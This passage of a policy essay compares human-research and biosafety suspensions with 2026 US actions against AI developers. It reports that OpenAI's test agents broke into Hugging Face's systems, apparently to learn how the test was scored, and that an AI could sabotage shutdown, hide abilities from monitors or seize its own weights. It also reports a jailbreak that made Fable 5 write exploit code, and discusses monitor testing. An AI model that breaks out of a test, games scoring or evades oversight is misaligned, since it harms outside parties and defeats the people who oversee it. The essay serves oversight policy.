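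Whitney, Dreger and Dreger's colleagues could all be right. Reviewers who judge compliance by records may give too much attention to a skin swab and miss a risky treatment that doctors give outside a formal study. Suspending research at more universities would not solve that problem.

### Who has to prove what

Federal law requires review before research begins, so OHRP does not have to prove an injury to justify stopping studies that skipped it. It does have to show that the review failed, and that the failure extends as far as the order. The larger claims need more:

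| Claim | Who has to prove it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The boards at suspended institutions had failed | OHRP | Strong at Hopkins and New York; at Duke, good evidence of faulty procedures |
| Suspensions made participants safer | Defenders of suspensions | No direct measurement |
| Fear of suspension made boards too cautious | Critics | Plausible incentives, testimony and examples, but no count of how common it is |
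| That extra caution cost lives | Critics | Rough estimates, mostly of the cost of review in general |

Nobody measured boards' decisions before and after the suspensions, which weakens both of the middle claims. Without that comparison, defenders can't cite the growth of compliance offices as proof of safety, nor can critics blame the crackdown for every slow or silly decision.

### Patients caught by the order

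The harm a suspension does to patients is more immediate. At Duke, the suspension led the cardiologist James Jollis to send a patient home on the first day of therapy, and the patient missed an experimental treatment for severe coronary disease. The Duke Chronicle did not report what happened to the patient afterwards.

The order's exception for people already enrolled limited this harm, and the Duke Chronicle reported that researchers kept open the studies that provided essential therapeutic benefits. The exception protects someone halfway through a course of chemotherapy much better than someone who has just arrived, and a patient on the first day of treatment might or might not count as enrolled. The newspaper's account does not make clear whether Jollis's patient had formally enrolled or whether anyone asked for an exception.

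Such a patient loses a chance of benefit, which may be small because the new treatment might not work and, in a randomized trial, the patient might not receive it. The order also left ordinary heart care available. But Henry Friedman's cancer patients at Duke had no other treatment left.

Someone with a slow disease can usually wait four days for a trial, but someone having a heart attack cannot. If a hospital enrolled one patient a week for whom a trial was the last option (again an invented figure), a suspension of Duke's length would usually affect one of them at most, and the 567 days in New York would affect 81. Longer suspensions frighten university leaders more, but they also harm patients more.

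OHRP can reduce this disruption by allowing new patients to join studies in exceptional cases, as it did at Hopkins. But somebody has to judge each case quickly, and the investigators and boards who know the patient best are the ones whose judgment OHRP has just questioned. Duke also caused some of the disruption itself by voluntarily pausing enrollment in privately funded studies.

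## Government orders and lawsuits against AI developers in 2026

The US government's most drastic action against an AI company in 2026 came in June, when it forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two products from all customers worldwide. Most of the company's research could continue. By contrast, when OHRP suspends a hospital's assurance, research stops but ordinary treatment continues.

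Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers build and test a model before customers can use it, so a government can act on the model's release, on the research behind it, or on both. The main US actions of 2026 mostly affected releases:

| Action | Date | Effect on release | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early government review | June 2 | Set up a voluntary review before release | None |
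| Export control order to Anthropic | June 12 to 30 | Stopped two models | Barred foreign employees from both models |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | June 26 to about July 8 | Limited it to about 20 companies | None |
| Unpublished review framework | From August | Delays models whose developers take part | Possible, through limits on employees' access |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Confirmed in October | None | None |
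| California's suit against OpenAI | November 16 | None yet | None yet |

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using that ability.

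At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

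The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not mention cybersecurity in the letter, according to Gizmodo. That concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

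The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks also said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. If so, officials tried persuasion first, as the enforcement pyramid recommends, but they gave it very little time. The order came only three days after the release, whereas OPRR had spent five months writing to Duke.

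Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, though Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the attack code could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers reported, so a more determined attacker might have got further. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

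Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is fair, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

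### A new use of export law

Export controls require companies to get a license before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's agency, can impose a license requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment required for a new regulation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

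Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

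Both grounds are open to challenge. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the license requirement covered every foreign person. It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. When a customer sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on Anthropic's servers. Whether such an answer is an export is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the government lacked that power.

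Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal theory was at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. The model's weights fit the law best, but a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and not ordinary customers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the order in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the department had applied the same standard to other models and whether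 it had given Anthropic a chance to correct the problem.

OHRP had a stronger legal basis at Hopkins and in New York than the Commerce Department had with Anthropic. Both institutions had signed assurances that OHRP could restrict, but Anthropic had signed nothing comparable that the department could suspend.

### Eighteen days and three commitments

The government lifted the order in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. This allowed a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use the model again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5, which had been public for about three days before the order, became available again the next day.

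According to Spencer Fane's summary of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

This resembles the bargains at Duke and Hopkins, where an acceptable plan was enough to end a full suspension within days. But OHRP listed each fault and the conditions for resuming research in letters that anyone could later read, while the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal if he did.

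### What changed inside the company

When Anthropic restored access, it announced that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to track reports of jailbreaks around the clock, opening a program for outside researchers to submit them, and setting up teams to work with the government on shared research.

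The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria:

1. how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
4. how easily an attacker can find it.

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic could therefore use the scale to argue against a similar order in future. The scale could also help officials, who had no agreed standard for deciding when to act.

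The order's effect on Anthropic's internal safety staff is harder to establish. The largest increase Anthropic reported came in the month before the launch, when it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from other teams. No order required it to do so. The company had also been working with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order, so some of its promises about early testing were probably already under discussion.

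The new monitoring team is the clearest addition, though Anthropic did not say how many people would work on it. The announcement did not give safety staff more authority to delay or stop a release. Most of the changes correct the fault that Amazon reported, much as Hopkins corrected the 31 points in OHRP's letter. These changes fit the information route to a stronger office better than the bargaining route, in which internal staff gain power over their colleagues.

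Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Critics of IRBs similarly complain that boards are overcautious.

The order had a small effect on research. For two weeks, it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models, even for safety work. It did not forbid Anthropic from training new models, and the company built and tested the new classifier while the order was in force.

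### Early review by the government

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

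Under one clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. The action against Anthropic seems to contradict this, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a stark contradiction. The legal conflict is narrower, because the clause limits only what that section authorizes, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those powers.

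OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, soon limited a release at the government's request. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to the public on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company instead gave them to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at about 20 companies and reported that the government had approved them, which implies more control than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, saying that it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. The request delayed the public release by about two weeks and did not restrict OpenAI's research.

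OpenAI agreed to this two weeks after the order against Anthropic, as general deterrence would predict. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says OpenAI certainly took note of what happened to its competitor. That is likely, but the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government, and it said agreeing to a short preview was the best way to a broad release.

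Kessler made the threat more directly at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The bureau was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. OHRP has 10 employees and could hardly make such a threat convincing.

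But the order gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid a similar order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic became public when Bloomberg obtained it. Unlike OHRP's letter to Hopkins, it contained no technical findings that others could check their own work against.

Politics further obscured the lesson for other companies. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the administration mattered more than fixing safeguards.

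### A license in practice

The administration completed its review framework in early August and went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The administration would share the details only with selected companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the White House meeting had agreed to this arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

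Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework, which covers "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, although a government could not switch those off after release the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access. If that limit applies to the developer's own employees, the framework could slow research as well as delay releases.

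The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces make one person's argument, although he cites people across the political spectrum who share his view.

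He argues that the separate steps amount to a license. The government decides which models to examine, helps choose who gets them early, and has shown that it can force a model off the market. In August 2026 he raised the possibility of officials secretly giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor. These abuses are hypothetical, but without published rules, outsiders would have difficulty detecting them.

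The arrangement still lacks some features of a license. No statute requires a developer to take part, and OpenAI agreed to its delay. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and then received an export control order for refusing. The framework is legally voluntary, but a company deciding whether to join has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Conner himself accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to provide it, with public disclosure and court review.

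### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported that OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, a week after Hugging Face reported the breach. The tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful GPT-5.6 model, and a more capable unreleased model. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, concluded that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

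A control on releases would not have prevented this. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for public release less than two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the other model had no customers. The danger arose in the company's own testing, which an institution-wide suspension of research would have covered. The export order and the GPT-5.6 request had little or no effect on that testing.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Politico saw the text before the bill was introduced (*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill would require companies to report incidents and to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order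 a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

Summaries of the bill differ on when the secretary could act. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes one that applies when a deployed model causes such harm. Under the first description, the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The second would not cover an unreleased model like the one involved at Hugging Face, at least until it was deployed.

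A company that defied a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, the length of Fable 5's suspension. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model. For a company at that threshold, the maximum daily penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the model. For a company earning $200 million a day (an invented figure), it would be only a tenth of daily revenue, and some executives might consider paying it.

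The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, used its existing subpoena power. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about safety. A subpoena makes a company hand over evidence but does not stop its work. The inquiry could still stop some work later, since Anthropic warned investors that it might lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

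California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court order requiring better isolation of test systems would restrict OpenAI's research, but a payment alone would leave its testing unchanged. The court would have to hear evidence from both sides before a final judgment, whereas Anthropic got no such hearing before the June order took effect.

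OpenAI later extended its internal monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It announced the change in October, before California sued, so the suit cannot have caused it. The FTC's inquiry and the House bill came early enough that they could have contributed, as did the break-in, which had embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company.

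Outside testing has the most specific connection to the change. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the researchers started. OpenAI then reported that it had closed the gap. The researchers had no power to shut anything down, but the threat of government action may have made the company more willing to allow the testing or to act on the findings.

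### Standing powers in Europe and the states

The European Commission has the broadest explicit power over releases. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to follow the Act's rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and turn any commitments the company offers into binding ones, much as OHRP accepts a corrective action plan. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026.

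A developer that intentionally or negligently disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine and cancel or reduce it.

California and New York rely on disclosure and much smaller penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised after passage, is due to take effect in January 2027. It limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives officials a general power to order a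 model off the market.

These laws can be useful even though a million-dollar fine is trivial to a frontier developer. Much smaller fines appear to have reduced violations at American paper mills, and a developer's public safety plan gives the attorney general something definite to enforce. The Commerce Department based its order to Anthropic on export control law, not on any such plan.

These laws cover research only in limited ways. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU's Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore recall a released model, but it would have much less power over a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

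## What an equivalent sanction for an AI developer would require

The powers that governments used against AI developers in 2026 mostly control which models a company may release. An equivalent of OHRP's sanction would stop a developer's research but let it keep serving existing customers, much as Johns Hopkins kept treating patients while its studies were suspended. OHRP can suspend research with one letter because the hospital has already signed a promise, named an official responsible for keeping it, and set up a review board whose duties are defined in federal law.

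### The parts of a research suspension

The table compares OHRP's system with the position of frontier developers in the United States. The pairings are inferences, since the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention human research. That bill, which would give the secretary of homeland security shutdown powers, is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in committee, though its sponsor wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

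| Part | Human research | Frontier developers now | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | An assurance, which HHS requires before it pays | Published safety plans in California, but no permission to operate depends on them | None |
| Responsible official | Signs the assurance | No general federal requirement | None |
| Internal body with legal powers | The IRB, which can stop a study | Safety teams, with whatever powers the company gives them | None |
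| Inspection | Officials can read IRB records and visit | Mostly voluntary testing before release | Subpoenas and investigations, plus on-site checks that a company obeyed an order |
| Trigger | Failure to follow the regulations | No published trigger for an export order | Four kinds of incident, all outside structured testing |
| Scope | Some or all HHS-supported human research | Mainly released models | Systems that the company offers to others |
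| Exceptions | Enrolled participants, where continuing is best for them | Case by case | None listed, but an order must be proportionate |
| Conditions for restart | In OHRP's letter | None published for the June export order | None |

Some of the missing parts would be easy to add. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a federal evaluation program. If a law made an approved plan a condition of training a large model, the plan would work much like an assurance. Without that condition, an official who finds that a company has broken its plan can seek a fine but has no permission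 to withdraw.

The internal body is harder to supply. A law modeled on the IRB rules would require an internal board to approve each large training run and each new use of powerful agents inside the company, and would forbid the chief executive from overruling a refusal. The board would also have to include an outside member and keep minutes that inspectors could read. The Kill Switch Act has no similar requirements, so a developer could comply with it fully while ignoring its own safety staff.

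The bill's trigger is also quite different from OHRP's. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of "covered incident":

1. a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
2. it does something its developer did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
3. it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
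4. humans lose control of it, for example because it gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of the four requires harm, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt, though summaries of the bill differed on this point. But none of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

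A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers are no longer in one. That might work, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing." The secretary could revise by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, but not what counts as an incident. The text on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the break-in so badly.

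OHRP asks whether an institution's system of review works, and an incident is only one way to find out. The AI counterpart would be a finding that a company had trained or used powerful systems without the review and monitoring it had promised. Such a rule would cover faults like OpenAI's unmonitored reinforcement learning runs, which outside researchers discovered in 2026, even if no agent had broken into anything.

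The bill gives the most detail about the first days after an order. The company must save the model's weights and its activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the bill does not set out how an order ends, and most of OHRP's correspondence with Hopkins was about ending the suspension.

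### Grants, customers and computing power

OHRP's power depends on federal grants. Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so stopping their grants would hardly slow them. To impose an equivalent sanction, the government would have to forbid a private company from using its own computers. That calls for a clearer law than the single sentence OHRP relies on, and a better right of appeal.

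Blocking sales is the simplest way to put pressure on a developer, and the export order to Anthropic showed that it works quickly. But it hurts customers first and lets the research continue. Investors might also apply pressure if a suspension of research delayed the next model, because much of what they are paying for is future products. That pressure would be indirect, and a company with plenty of cash could withstand it.

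Computing power is the closest thing to a federal grant, because no developer can train a frontier model without a lot of it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid "operating license" to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an academic proposal for a small extra processor on each AI chip that would hold a digital certificate, which a regulator might have to renew periodically. The researchers acknowledged that not all their ideas were feasible or free of drawbacks.

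Developers can use the same chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions, so letting a chip's license expire would stop both. A regulator could avoid this by licensing large training runs instead of chips and requiring data centers to confirm that a suspended run had stopped. This would need inspectors and records but no new hardware.

### Texas A&M and permission to hold dangerous germs

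The United States already has a research sanction that works by withholding permission. Laboratories must register with the government before they possess "select agents", which are listed germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the part of the program that covers human disease. The requirement depends on what a laboratory holds, not on who funds it, so it covers companies too. GAO counted 73 commercial laboratories among the high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC in 2008.

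In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne germs. Two months later, three other workers tested positive for exposure to Q fever. The university reported neither incident at the time. It told the CDC about the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked for its records.

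| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 16–18, 2007 | CDC inspectors visit |
| April 20, 2007 | The CDC orders the university to stop work with *Brucella* |
| June 30, 2007 | The CDC extends the order to all select agents |
| July 23–27, 2007 | 18 investigators carry out a full review |
| August 31, 2007 | The CDC issues a 21-page report and continues the suspension |
| February 20, 2008 | The university announces a $1 million fine, with work still suspended |

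Most of these dates come from AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The June order affected five laboratories and 120 employees. Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007) called it the first time the CDC had halted all such research at a facility pending an inspection. The CDC also threatened to withdraw the university's permission permanently, according to The EDU Ledger's *CDC Suspends Texas A&M Bioweapons Research*.

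The CDC had good reason to extend the order beyond *Brucella*. *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (CIDRAP News, 2007) summarizes the agency's report, which describes experiments the CDC had never approved, three missing vials and at least seven cases in which people without approval had access to select agents. Like the Hopkins boards' files, these findings were evidence that the whole system had failed, not just one laboratory. Before work could restart, the university had to correct every problem and inspectors had to come back and check.

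Texas A&M had expected to restart its biodefense experiments by the end of 2007, but in late December its chancellor said the CDC had given no indication of when the ban would end, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007). The full suspension had lasted 235 days by the day the university announced the fine. If a regulator publishes conditions for ending a suspension but no timetable for inspection, the suspended organization can be left waiting long after it believes it has met them.

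The $1 million fine was far above the usual $12,000 to $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The university's new president, Elsa Murano, had offered it in the hope of restarting research sooner. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that the suspended work made up about 1% of the university's $570 million in yearly research spending. At that rate, the 235-day suspension halted about $3.7 million of research, more than three times the fine. The university planned to pay from its research compliance funds, so the penalty would use money meant for preventing violations.

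Under the rules, each registered institution also has a "Responsible Official". HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of penalties kept by the health department's inspector general, attributes several of the alleged failures to that official, such as failing to ensure that the university corrected faults found in yearly inspections. The entry mentions only "a Texas university", but the details match this case. The university denied liability, as institutions that settle such cases do.

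This is a better precedent for AI than OHRP's sanction in that it does not depend on grants. A developer could need a registration to train or hold any model above a set level of ability, and a regulator could suspend that registration. The sanction would also be narrow. A suspended AI company could keep working with its older and smaller models, as Texas A&M could with the other 99% of its research.

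The program's weaknesses would carry over as well. GAO found in 2009 that a high-containment laboratory with no select agents did not have to register, so the government did not know how many such laboratories existed. An AI rule that used computing cost as its threshold would similarly miss a cheaper model with the same dangerous abilities. GAO also judged that inventory control of germs could not be completely effective, because nobody can count the bacteria in a flask. Model weights would pose a similar problem, because they are a file that is at least as easy to copy as bacteria are to grow.

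### One incident, from report to restart

An invented case shows how the parts might fit together. A developer is testing its newest agents, which it has not released, on a simulated company network. Someone misconfigures the network, and the agents reach the internet and break into a real software firm. The developer reports this within three days. Inspectors find that the developer's internal review board never approved the test, that nobody was monitoring its training runs, and that a research director had overruled a safety engineer who asked for a delay.

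The head of a federal AI safety agency would issue an emergency order lasting up to 14 days. The agency's technical staff would have to sign written findings, which the agency would publish after removing details useful to an attacker. An independent panel whose members serve fixed terms would have to approve any extension, after a hearing at which the company could respond. A federal court could review the panel's decision.

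The company would have to pause every large training run and stop its employees from using the newest agents, including for writing code. Pausing a run need not lose much work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Cutting off the agents is also practical. Axios describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single agent or a whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs, though the claim that agents cannot evade it comes from Salesforce.

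During the suspension, customers keep the models they already have, and the developer's employees can go back to older agents. Anthropic's customers had a similar fallback during the June order, when Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, according to Levin's *What Anthropic’s Export-Control Shutdown Reveals About AI Governance*. The suspended developer may also fix security flaws, investigate the break-in and run safety tests that the agency has approved.

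Research restarts in stages, each with its own evidence:

| Earliest date | What may resume | Evidence the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | Small experiments on isolated computers | Outside testers spend a week trying to get out of the repaired test network and fail |
| Day 30 | Employees' use of the newest agents | Monitors catch all of 60 break-in attempts that outside testers have planted |
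| Day 45 | Large training runs, one at a time | The internal board approves each run in writing, and an outside monitor agrees |
| Day 225 | Normal operation without the outside monitor | Audits find that the board examined each run properly and that nobody overruled it |

The test uses 60 planted attempts because monitors that missed one attempt in 20 would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A perfect score is therefore fairly good evidence that the monitors miss fewer than one in 20. It is weaker evidence about real attempts, because those may be cleverer than planted ones and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

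The agency must also meet deadlines, a protection Texas A&M did not have. It has ten days to inspect after the company says a stage is complete. If the agency misses that deadline, the panel decides on the evidence it already has.

The internal safety team gains the most at day 45. From then on, its board can refuse a training run, and the chief executive cannot reverse the refusal. The head of the team can also take a dispute directly to the agency. These powers would have changed the outcome for the safety engineer, whose objection the research director had been free to ignore.

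The team could also lose authority. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, outside bodies took over some of the power to stop studies, and an AI company's staff could likewise be left keeping records while outsiders make the decisions. For this reason, the board's approvals in the example need the outside monitor's agreement, but the monitor cannot overturn a refusal and leaves after six months. If the board had approved the dangerous test without careful review, the agency would have grounds to replace its members first.

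Suppose, again with invented figures, that the paused work uses $20 million of computing a day and that the next model would earn $30 million a day more than the current one. A 45-day delay then costs $900 million in extra computing and $1.35 billion in lost income, or $2.25 billion in all. With a 1% chance of suspension each year, the expected loss is $22.5 million a year, enough to pay for a sizable safety team. No customer would lose service during the suspension, and the company could reduce its loss by using the idle chips to serve customers.

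### Harm to users and help to rivals

Critics of the order to Anthropic objected that it hurt the people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the order harmed people who defend computer systems. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who called the order an "own goal". A research suspension would avoid most of this harm because existing services would keep running, but users would wait longer for improvements, including better defenses.

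The reply fails if the danger comes from a model that customers already use. The government would then also need the power to recall the model, and would have to weigh the damage from switching it off. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown measures. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, argues that a power to order shutdowns can be dangerous too.

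 Suspending research carries less of that risk, since no hospital or power grid depends on a model that is still in training.

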